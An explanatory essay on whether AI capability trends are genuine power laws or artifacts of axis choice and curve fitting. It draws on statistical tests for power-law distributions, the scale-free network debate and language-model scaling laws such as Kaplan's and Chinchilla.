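# Are AI Capability Trends Real Power Laws or Artifacts of Plotting and Fitting?

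## Power laws, exponentials and saturating curves

Researchers tend to plot AI progress on logarithmic axes, where the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Many AI records fall close to a straight line on such axes, and forecasters extend the line to estimate what AI systems will be able to do and when. The reliability of these forecasts depends on which curve the data actually follow, because several quite different curves look straight over a limited range.

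Four terms recur in these plots. Training loss is a model's error as it learns to predict its data, which for a language model means predicting the next fragment of text. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train or run a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the Berkeley non-profit METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically need for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing.

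### The curves and the plots that straighten them

| Curve | Formula | Where it is straight | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = a·x^k | Log-log plot (both axes logarithmic) | Doubling x always multiplies y by 2^k |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(bt) | Semi-log plot, vertical axis logarithmic | y doubles every 0.69/b units of time |
| Logarithmic | y = a + b·log x | Semi-log plot, horizontal axis logarithmic | Doubling x always adds the same amount to y |
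| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t−m))) | Neither | Nearly exponential at first, steepest at time m, then level at the ceiling L |
| Hyperbolic | y = a / (T − t) | Neither | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before; infinite at time T |

The area of a square is a power law in the length of its side, with exponent k = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides of y = a·x^k gives log y = log a + k·log x, so a plot of log y against log x is a straight line with slope k. Taking natural logarithms of the exponential y = a·e^(bt) gives log y = log a + bt, so a plot of log y against t is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate b.

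A logistic curve is hard to tell from an exponential early on. The percentage by which it falls below the exponential it initially follows equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. A logistic at 2% of its ceiling is 2% below the exponential, and one at 10% is 10% below. These gaps are too small to see in measurements that are uncertain by tens of per cent. By the time the bend is clear, the curve has completed much of its rise.

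Hyperbolic growth departs from the exponential in the other direction, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months, and the formula reaches infinity after two years. No real quantity does that, so a hyperbola can only describe growth until some limit slows it. Long before the date T, the doubling time shrinks so slowly that the curve also looks exponential.

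### Three uses of the term "power law"

In statistics, "power law" usually refers to a distribution, which describes how often values of different sizes occur among many observations of one quantity. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) defines it by a probability density proportional to x^(−α), with α typically between 2 and 3. City sizes are a familiar candidate. The average city, town or village in the 2000 US census had 8,226 inhabitants, but this average is of little use because much of the population lives in places several orders of magnitude larger. The density would be infinite at x = 0, so the law can hold only above some minimum value, and in practice it often describes only the tail of the data. Statisticians designed their formal tests for this kind of data. The tests compare how probable the observations are under rival distributions.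 In AI, the difficulties of a benchmark's problems are an example of such data.

AI researchers more often mean a scaling law, which relates an input to an error rather than describing how often something occurs. An engineer trains models of several sizes, records the loss of each and fits a curve to the results. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) cites early work on images, text and audio that found exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 for loss against compute. The exponent was about −0.05 for the language models that OpenAI plotted in 2020. As a result, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), halving the loss from 6 to 3 took 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

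Trends over calendar time plot capability against model release dates. The usual claim is exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on a semi-log plot and would curve upwards on a log-log plot. METR's time horizon, for instance, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method for estimating each horizon does not use release dates, so it did not build in the observed exponential pattern. If growth followed a power law in time, such as the square of the years elapsed, the doubling time would keep lengthening.

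### From a power law in compute to an exponential in time

Scaling laws and time trends meet in the growth of compute. Suppose compute grows exponentially, C = C₀·e^(bt), and a capability Y follows a power law in compute, Y = a·C^k. Substituting the first into the second gives

Y = a·C₀^k · e^(kbt),

which is an exponential in time with growth rate kb. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, has estimated that training compute grew about fourfold a year. With k = 1/2, a capability would then double every year. With the loss exponent of −0.05, the loss would fall by about 7% a year. This explains how the same scaling law can look dismal per unit of compute and respectable per year, which is Forethought's resolution of its paradox: companies kept multiplying the input.

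Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years are related by a power law, whether or not one drives the other. For example, a power law would relate the balance of a savings account to the size of a bacterial colony if both grew exponentially. Exponential growth in both compute and capability therefore cannot establish that compute produces capability.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply the missing causal step with a model. They let the time horizon depend on training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor for better algorithms, and they assume that the compute companies spend on experiments sets the pace at which algorithms improve. Once that process settles down, the result is

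growth rate of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute.

Here γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training compute, λ describes how readily experiments yield better algorithms, and β describes how fast new ideas get harder to find. Horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have stayed constant, which is the defining property of a power law.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Log horizon rose roughly linearly with log compute over about four orders of magnitude. With a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, and 95% after they corrected for how the larger models divided compute between parameters and data. This evidence is only suggestive.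 The line levelled off somewhat at the top, most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the three researchers do not call the result decisive. Their model also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, so it rules out from the start a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more hardware.

If the power law does hold, slower compute growth changes the curve against time but not the power law itself. If k = 1/2 again and compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year, capability doubles every two years instead of every year, and the semi-log plot against time has a kink. On the log-log plot against compute, the new points stay on the old line. An analyst who had only the first plot might fit a logistic curve and wrongly conclude that capability was approaching a ceiling.

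Longer lead times are a reason to expect such a kink. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, estimates that a company needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion of AI chips, but one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre and two to three years for a very large one with its own power plant. Conversely, a straight time trend can hide worsening returns to compute for as long as companies raise their spending fast enough to make up the difference.

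### What can make a line an artifact

A trend line is an artifact to the extent that it comes from the analyst's choices rather than the thing measured. The easiest choice to spot is the scale of the axes. When OpenAI launched its o1 model in 2024, it plotted accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against the logarithm of compute, and the points rose in a straight line. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) treats that line as a warning, because each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. A logarithmic vertical axis, by contrast, makes explosive growth look modest. The range of the axes matters too, since plotting software commonly fits both to the data, and a power law with exponent 0.05 can then run from corner to corner just like one with exponent 1. A score that cannot exceed 100% must eventually trace an S-shape,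 even if its middle stretch, from about 20% to 80%, looks straight.

The same progress can look exponential or linear depending on the measure. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares METR's time horizons, which curve upwards, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks and that rises in a shallow line. Lewis argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. On METR's own tasks, Lewis estimates that each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in score become exponential gains in minutes. Neither measure is false, but the claim that AI is improving exponentially is about minutes, and extending it to ability takes a further argument.

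Scoring rules can also make steady improvement look sudden. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe experiments in which apparent leaps in arithmetic vanished when researchers replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a measure of how far the answer was from correct. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting a five-digit answer entirely right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

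The choice of formula also affects the forecast. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. METR's own logistic fits had put that point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make their own forecast. They had a point, since the same data were consistent with both curves. Later data counted against the slowdown, though. METR kept adding new models to its plot until May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the extended data and still found an exponential increase. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving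 rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Analysts who use the same data and formula can still get different curves if they fit them differently. Analysts traditionally estimate the exponent of a power-law distribution by fitting a least-squares line to a histogram on log-log axes, but Clauset and colleagues show that this method produces systematic errors under common conditions. ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* dropped METR's assumption that the human working time for each task is known exactly. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

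The choice of data points can matter as much as any of this. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to the end of 2030 using a least-squares line fitted to the logged 80% time horizons of only 10 of the 32 models in METR's dataset, those with "gpt" in their names. The last of these models dates from November 2025, so the projection runs five years beyond its data. Over that period, a doubling time of six months instead of seven gives a value nearly three times as high.

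For each AI curve, it matters whether the line fits better than the alternatives, especially on data not used to fit it, and whether any forecast would change if an alternative were right. Over a short range, the choice of curve often makes little difference to the forecast. A logistic at 2% of its ceiling will, two doublings later, be only about 8% below the exponential. Forecasts of distant milestones are more sensitive to the assumed trend. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced steady compute growth with OpenAI's own spending projections, the forecast date at which AI completes month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033.

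## How statisticians test for a power law

The standard test for a power-law distribution is a three-step procedure that Clauset and colleagues published in 2007. It applies to a list of observations of one quantity, such as the populations of towns. The analyst first estimates the exponent α and the minimum value x_min above which the law holds, then checks whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data, and finally compares the power law with rival distributions. Many published claims of power laws relied only on the first step, which researchers often did incorrectly.

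### Why a line through the log-log plot misleads

The traditional method is to fit a least-squares line to a log-log histogram, an approach that goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late nineteenth century. The line minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between it and the plotted points, and its steepness is the estimate of α.

Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 artificial numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. With histogram bins of equal width, the fitted line gave an exponent of 1.39. The regression formula gave a standard error of 0.05, so the estimate was more than twenty standard errors from the true value, and nothing in the output showed a problem.

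The problems start in the tail, where many bins hold one observation or none, as Virkar and Clauset (2012) point out in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*. Zero has no logarithm, so empty bins drop off the plot. The remaining bins are those where an observation happened to fall, which makes the tail look higher and the fitted line flatter. Least squares also assumes bell-shaped noise around each point, and the logarithms of small counts do not scatter that way.

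A cumulative plot, which shows the share of observations at or above each value, is smoother and gives better slopes. But its neighbouring points share most of their observations, so the regression overstates its precision. In one of the trials it returned 2.4869 with a stated error of 0.0003, although the true value was over forty standard errors away. Goldstein, Morris and Yen had already found in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* that log-log line fits were biased and inaccurate, and they recommended maximum likelihood instead.

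Researchers often cite a high r², the share of variation that the fitted line explains, as proof of a good fit. A low r² is informative but rare, because a lognormal can also closely follow a straight line on log-log axes over many orders of magnitude.

### Estimating the exponent and where the tail begins

Maximum likelihood picks the exponent under which the observed data would have been most probable. For a continuous quantity the answer has a simple form:

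α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min), with a standard error of about (α − 1)/√n.

The sum runs over the n observations at or above x_min. For example, if x_min = 10 and the observations are 12, 15, 20, 40 and 150, their ratios to x_min are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 15. The natural logarithms of these ratios add up to 5.38, so α = 1 + 5/5.38 = 1.93, with an error of 0.93/√5, or 0.42. Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50. On their 10,000 artificial numbers the formula gave α = 2.50 ± 0.02.

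Whole-number data require a different formula, or at least the continuous formula with x_min lowered by one half. When the three researchers applied the continuous formula unchanged to whole-number data with a true exponent of 2.5, it gave an estimate of 4.46.

An estimate of this kind can't show whether the data follow a power law. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) explains that this is because the formula depends on the data only through their geometric mean. In the example above that mean is 29.3, so five observations all equal to 29.3 would also give α = 1.93, even though identical values clearly don't follow a power law.

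The formula also needs a value for x_min. Setting it too low lets observations that do not follow the law bias the exponent, and setting it too high throws away good data. Maximum likelihood cannot choose x_min, because changing x_min changes which observations are included in the fit. Clauset and colleagues instead fit the exponent at each candidate x_min and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted law. They keep the x_min with the smallest distance.

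In tests, the method worked well when the tail held about 1,000 observations or more. Real tails are often smaller than the size of the full data set suggests. The 2000 US census listed 19,447 cities, towns and villages, but the method placed x_min at about 52,000 inhabitants, which left 580 places in the tail. The claim that American city sizes follow a power law therefore applies to only about 3% of them.

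### Checking that the power law is plausible

The second step measures how badly the power law fits and asks how often a true power law would fit as badly by chance. It uses a bootstrap, which means a simulation built from the data themselves:

1. Fit the power law to the real data and record the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
2. Generate an artificial data set of the same size. Draw values from the fitted law for the tail, and pick values at random from the real observations below x_min for the rest.
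3. Fit a new power law to the artificial data, with its own exponent and its own x_min, and record its distance.
4. Repeat this about 2,500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger distance than the real one.

The refitting in step 3 is needed because a fitted curve lies closer to its own data than the true curve does. An analyst who instead measured the artificial sets against the original law would overestimate their distances and get too high a p-value.

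Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. A low p-value therefore counts against the power law, whereas in most research it supports the researcher's hypothesis. A high p-value is only weak support, because with 100 observations or fewer the test typically failed to reject a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution.

### Comparing the power law with its rivals

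The third step sets the power law against other distributions, each fitted to the same tail. For every observation the analyst takes the logarithm of its probability density under the power law, p₁, and subtracts the logarithm of its density under the rival, p₂. The log likelihood ratio is the sum

R = Σ [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)].

A positive R favours the power law and a negative R favours the rival. Chance can also produce either sign, so analysts use a test devised by the econometrician Quang Vuong. They divide R by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual differences. If the two distributions fit equally well, the result behaves like a draw from the standard normal distribution. A result above about 1.64 or below about −1.64 gives p < 0.1, and they can trust the sign of R. A result closer to zero leaves the comparison undecided.

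Statisticians usually compare the power law with the exponential, the lognormal, the stretched exponential (whose tail falls more slowly than an exponential's but faster than a power law's) and the power law with an exponential cut-off. The cut-off version has density proportional to x^(−α)·e^(−λx), so it follows a power law up to a certain size, beyond which the exponential factor makes the tail fall faster. Setting λ = 0 gives the pure power law, so the cut-off version can never fit worse than the pure power law, and the comparison needs a modified test of whether the extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would.

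Analysts cannot test a power law against every alternative, and some curve with enough parameters will always fit better. They therefore have to use their knowledge of the subject to choose which alternatives to test.

### What the procedure found

Clauset and colleagues applied all three steps to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. The goodness-of-fit test ruled out a power law for seven: wildfires, earthquakes, wealth, hits on websites, links to websites, the sizes of files requested over the web, and a bacterium's metabolic network. The other 17 were consistent with a power law.

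The lognormal comparisons are much less favourable to the power law. At p < 0.1, 18 of the 24 comparisons in the published tables are undecided, five favour the lognormal and one favours the power law. That one is for the web files, for which the first test had already ruled out a power law. So none of the 17 data sets that passed the first test fitted a power law significantly better than a lognormal.

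| Data set | Observations in tail | α | Goodness-of-fit p | Power law against lognormal | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in *Moby Dick* | 2,958 | 1.95 | 0.49 | Undecided | Good |
| US cities | 580 | 2.37 | 0.76 | Undecided | Moderate |
| Wars, by deaths | 70 | 1.7 | 0.20 | Undecided | Moderate |
| Solar flares | 1,711 | 1.79 | 1.00 | Undecided | Only with cut-off |
| Telephone calls received | 102,592 | 2.09 | 0.63 | Lognormal better | Only with cut-off |
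| Earthquakes | 11,697 | 1.64 | 0.00 | Lognormal better | Only with cut-off |
| Web file sizes | 6,794 | 2.48 | 0.00 | Power law better | None |

A power law can have a high p-value and still fit worse than an alternative. For solar flares, the p-value was 1.00, the highest possible, yet a power law with a cut-off fitted clearly better. For web file sizes, the power law beat the lognormal, but both fitted the data badly. A convincing power law must therefore both avoid rejection and fit better than its rivals. The three researchers gave their top rating only to word frequencies, and even that was generous, because the comparison with the lognormal was undecided (p = 0.69).

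This distinction explains a disagreement about how to summarise the results. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws* criticised a *Science* article for claiming that the overwhelming majority of reported power laws had failed statistical testing. That claim is wrong if failing means being rejected by the goodness-of-fit test, which rejected only seven of 24, but it is close to right if failing means not beating the lognormal.

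### A worked example: the lognormal that looks straight

The lognormal is hard to rule out because its log-log plot bends so gently. Its density is proportional to (1/x)·exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the slope of the log-log plot:

slope = −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ².

On a log-log plot, a power law has a constant slope, while a lognormal's slope steepens steadily. Over a hundredfold range of x, the lognormal's slope changes by ln(100)/σ² = 4.6/σ². The change is 4.6 when σ = 1, which is easy to see, but only 0.51 when σ = 3.

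On log-log axes, the slope of a lognormal density with σ = 3 and a median of 1 (μ = 0) steepens from −1.26 at 10 to −1.77 at 1,000. Over that range, the density falls about a thousandfold, and a well-placed straight line is never off by more than about 15%. A common rule of thumb is that a candidate power law should look straight over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes, and this lognormal would pass.

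To see the bend, an analyst would need to measure the density with an error below 15%. A histogram bin with 40 observations fluctuates by about 16% by chance, so each bin would need more than 40. Of 100 observations from this lognormal, about 22 would exceed 10 and only one would exceed 1,000, so no bin in the tail would come near that count.

The error becomes serious when someone extends the line. At x = 100,000, two orders of magnitude beyond the range of the fit, the straight line overstates the lognormal's density about twelvefold. Clauset and colleagues likewise warn that, for rare large events such as major earthquakes, distributions that nobody can tell apart within the data can imply enormously different frequencies outside it.

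A lognormal can also approximate a power law as closely as one likes. If σ grows while μ falls so that μ/σ² stays fixed, the slope over any given range approaches the constant −1 + μ/σ². Some lognormal therefore closely matches any true power law, but no power law matches a lognormal with a modest σ as closely. This is why Virkar and Clauset's simulations needed about 20,000 observations to decide reliably for a true power law with α = 2.5 over a lognormal, but only about 200 to decide against the power law when the data came from a lognormal with σ = 2.

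### What binning costs

Virkar and Clauset adapted each step of the procedure to data that come only as counts within ranges, or bins, such as the number of earthquakes with sizes between one power of ten and the next. They also measured how much information is lost. For exponents above 3, bins that grow by powers of ten can need nearly eight times as many observations as bins that grow by powers of two to estimate the exponent equally accurately.

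Binning can also change the test's result. The test rejected the power law for the raw earthquake data, with p = 0.00. After Virkar and Clauset grouped the same earthquakes by powers of ten, p rose to 0.18 and the test no longer rejected the power law, because binning had removed detail. Across 12 binned data sets, they found none in which the power law both fitted well and beat the alternatives.

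*Tunable robustness in power-law inference* (2023) nevertheless recommends logarithmic binning as the first step. The standard tests respond to fine detail, so a harmless error such as rounding to the nearest tenth can make them reject data that otherwise follow a power law, while distributions that visibly curve over their whole range can pass. Binning by order of magnitude smooths out small errors and gives the overall shape more weight. Fine bins keep more of the information in exact measurements, but coarse bins are safer when the recorded values are rough.

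### The dispute over scale-free networks

The largest application of the procedure is to networks. A node's degree is the number of connections it has, and researchers call a network scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported this pattern in three networks and explained it by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Over the next two decades, many researchers came to treat the pattern as nearly universal.

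In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. Many contained several graphs, such as separate counts of incoming and outgoing links, so Broido and Clauset sorted each data set by how many of its graphs met increasingly strict conditions.

| Category | Main condition | Share of data sets |
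|---|---|---|
| Super-weak | No rival beats the power law in at least half the graphs | 46% |
| Weakest | The test does not reject the power law in at least half the graphs | 29% |
| Weak | As "weakest", with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% |
| Strong | As "weak" and "super-weak", with an exponent between 2 and 3 | 10% |
| Strongest | Nearly all the graphs meet the "strong" conditions | 4% |
| Not scale-free | Neither "super-weak" nor "weakest" | 49% |

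The lognormal fit better than the power law in 48% of the data sets and worse in 12%, and the comparison was inconclusive in the other 40%. Information criteria, which score a model on its fit minus a penalty for each parameter, gave similar results when used instead of the likelihood ratio test.

The mix of networks affected the totals somewhat. Fungal growth networks made up 28% of the collection, and they would not be expected to follow a power law because they spread across a surface. Excluding them raised the "strongest" share to only 5%, but the "weakest" share to 40%. Differences between fields were larger, with 28% of technological networks and no social networks meeting the "strong" conditions.

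A separate survey of biochemical networks, *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks*, found that only 6% of the graphs passed the goodness-of-fit test. At least 98% of the graphs had 50 or more nodes in the tail, so small tails do not explain the low pass rate.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* that an earlier version of Broido and Clauset's paper set too strict a standard. Real networks grow through mixed and noisy processes, so searching them for an exact power law is like expecting Newton's laws to give perfect results in a world with friction. Even preferential attachment, the textbook mechanism, does not produce an exact power law. They proposed a looser definition in which the share of nodes with degree above k is ℓ(k)·k^(−(α−1)), where ℓ is any slowly varying function, meaning that ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches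 1 as k grows, for every fixed t > 0.

They then applied three estimators that converge on the right exponent for any distribution of this kind. They called a network power-law if all three estimates of the exponent α were below 5, a limit they describe as arbitrary. In a collection of 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes each, 49% of the undirected networks met this criterion.

Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no hypothesis test can exist for the looser definition. It restricts the distribution only in the limit of infinitely large degrees, so below any finite size the distribution may have any shape. Their 49% therefore counts networks with similar exponent estimates, none of which has passed a test it could have failed. Virkar and Clauset had already argued that if a quantity follows a power law only beyond the observed range, the sample gives no evidence of the mechanisms that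 make power laws interesting.

Other critics doubt the test itself. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) uses a method from physics that compares a network with smaller samples of itself, and concludes that many networks are scale-free after all. It warns that the standard test can wrongly reject a power law when observations depend on one another, as the degrees of linked nodes do.

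In the newest critique, *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Wang (2026) proved for two standard network models that choosing x_min by the smallest distance leaves an error in the exponent about as large as the confidence interval. Wang also refitted 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection with a version of the method that can include only some of the nodes tied at the threshold. In 9.9% of them, changing how many tied nodes were included moved the exponent across 3, the boundary between finite and infinite variance. In a coauthorship network of physicists, the automatic choice kept 58 people and gave an exponent of about 7, while a search over a restricted range kept 579 and gave about 4.

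These criticisms weaken the precise percentages more than the main result. A wrong exponent can move a network in or out of the "strong" category, but it does not explain why the lognormal did at least as well in 88% of cases. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, suggests that adjusting the terminology would remove much of the controversy, and the numbers support this. Exact power laws that fit better than the alternatives, which extrapolation requires, are rare among networks, whereas heavy tails that look roughly like power laws are common.

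### What carries over to AI trends

The procedure applies directly to AI data that form a distribution, such as success rates across the problems of a benchmark. Most benchmarks have hundreds or a few thousand problems, far fewer than the 20,000 observations at which the tests favoured a true power law in Virkar and Clauset's simulations.

Scaling laws and time trends are regressions that pair an input, such as compute or a release date, with an output. They have no x_min, tail or probability density to normalise, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and its bootstrap do not apply. The case against least squares concerned the logarithms of histogram counts, so it does not automatically carry over. If the errors in the logarithm of the output are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the least-squares line is the maximum-likelihood fit.

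Those conditions are hard to meet, and an analyst needs an error model that matches the actual errors in the measurements. Scores for different AI models usually come from the same test problems, so one flawed problem can shift many points at once. A developer's successive models share data and methods, which makes them less like independent draws. Some points are also much less certain than others, but a plain least-squares line weights them all equally. Ignoring these features tends to make the confidence interval too narrow, as it did for the cumulative plots.

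A high r² is as poor a test of a power law in a regression as it is in a histogram. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to log time horizon against log compute and explained 91% of the variation, but a straight line could fit a gently curved relation about as well, so the line needs to be compared with a curve.

Statisticians can make that comparison with information criteria. If L is the highest likelihood that a model with k parameters can reach on n points, the Akaike criterion is 2k − 2 ln L and the Bayesian criterion is k ln n − 2 ln L. Lower is better, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for adding it. With normally distributed errors and 12 points, adding one curvature term to a straight line has to cut the sum of squared errors by about 15% under the Akaike criterion and 19% under the Bayesian one. The Akaike criterion corrected for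 small samples requires a cut of about a third.

When none of the candidates improves the fit enough to justify its extra parameters, statisticians keep the straight line by default. This is the regression counterpart of "not rejected". Suppose that 12 models, evenly spaced in time, show six doublings of a capability, and that each measurement is typically off by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. The doubling time could triple or shrink to a third between the first model and the last, and the curvature would still be less than two standard errors from zero. Data from a dozen frontier models are therefore compatible with steady growth, a marked slowdown and a marked acceleration.

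In cross-validation, the analyst fits a curve to some of the points, measures its error on the rest, and repeats this with different points left out. Clauset and colleagues list it among the sound alternatives to the likelihood ratio test. For trends, leaving out points at random mostly tests whether the curve can fill gaps, which an exponential and a logistic do almost equally well. A forecaster needs to know how well the curve predicts beyond its last point, so the analyst should fit it only to AI models released before a given date and test it on the later ones.

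This kind of out-of-sample test most closely matches how people use AI trends, and it is hard to pass by adding parameters, because an overfitted curve usually extrapolates badly. Its main weakness is again the shortage of data. If an analyst fits nine of the 12 models and predicts the other three, those three may share a training method or a test problem, and one lucky forecast is weak evidence that the next will be accurate. Analysts can get stronger evidence by repeating the test from several starting dates and publishing forecasts before the new models appear.

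## Training loss and the fitted scaling laws

Scaling laws for language models usually describe the loss on text that the model did not train on. Researchers split this text into tokens (words or fragments of words), take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, reverse the sign and average over the text. A loss of 2.5 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2.5), or about 8%. Engineers fit a scaling law to a series of models, called a scaling ladder, and use the formula to predict the loss of a larger model that they have not yet trained.

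The formula predates large language models. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), Cortes and colleagues in 1994 were the first to model a neural network's test error as a power law in the amount of training data plus a constant. Hestness and colleagues showed in 2017 that the same form held over many orders of magnitude. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), adds that Hestness's curves covered translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and that better architectures changed only the constant. This constant is the loss floor, the error that remains however large the model becomes, because no reader can always guess the next word.

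### From Kaplan's formulas to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on web text. They fitted the loss to a pure power law with no floor, L = (x₀/x)^α, in each of three inputs. Each law applies when the other inputs are not limiting performance.

| Input | Exponent α | Range covered | Increase that halves the loss |
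|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | About 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens (D) | 0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion | About 1,500-fold |
| Compute (C) | 0.050 | Eight orders of magnitude | About a million-fold |

Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from these lines at the upper end but noted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero.

They also used the fits to work out how to divide compute between model size and data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens, and with C fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Their formulas implied that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language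 Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, two flagship models of the period, were trained on only one to two tokens per parameter.

DeepMind's researchers came to a different answer two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and fitted

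L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss floor, the second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. For a fixed budget, the best split is where 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1% more data, which means αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If the exponents are equal, this simplifies to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which does not change with the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close enough for parameters and data to grow at equal rates, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

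"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its result by using Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on four times the data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and it outperformed Gopher. It used at least 12 times as much compute as any model in the fit could have, so the result held well beyond the fitted range. Developers now often deliberately exceed 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a larger one.

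### What a floor does to the slope

Suppose that loss follows a power law above a floor c, so that L = c + a·N^(−α). Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − c) = log a − α·log N. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses this identity to show that only the loss above the floor is straight on log-log axes. Kaplan's plots showed the whole loss. Its slope comes from differentiating log L with respect to log N:

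apparent slope = −α · (L − c)/L.

If the loss is 2.5 and the floor is 2.0, only a fifth of the loss lies above the floor. The curve on a log-log plot is then a fifth as steep as the true exponent, and it keeps flattening as the loss falls. The following values are for an exponent of α = 0.3, a floor of c = 2.0 and a loss of 3.0 for the smallest model.

| Size relative to the smallest model | Loss | Share of loss above the floor | Apparent exponent |
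|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 33% | 0.100 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 20% | 0.060 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 11% | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 6% | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 2.06 | 3% | 0.009 |

An analyst who had only the first three rows might not notice the bend. A straight line on log-log axes through the first and third points has an exponent of 0.062 and is never more than 4% off between them. Extended to the largest size, however, the line predicts a loss of 1.69, which is 18% too low and below the floor.

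The floor explains most of the gap between the exponents that different teams publish. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) contrasts Kaplan's exponent of about 0.048 with Hoffmann's values of about 0.3, yet finds that the two laws have similar slopes for training runs between roughly 10^19 and 10^22 operations and diverge strongly outside that range. Hoffmann's exponents apply separately to parameters (α) and data (β), and only to the loss above the floor. When a developer splits compute C optimally, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.15) when both exponents are 0.3. If the loss is 2.5 and the floor is 1.7, the apparent exponent for the total loss is 0.15 × 0.8/2.5, or 0.048.

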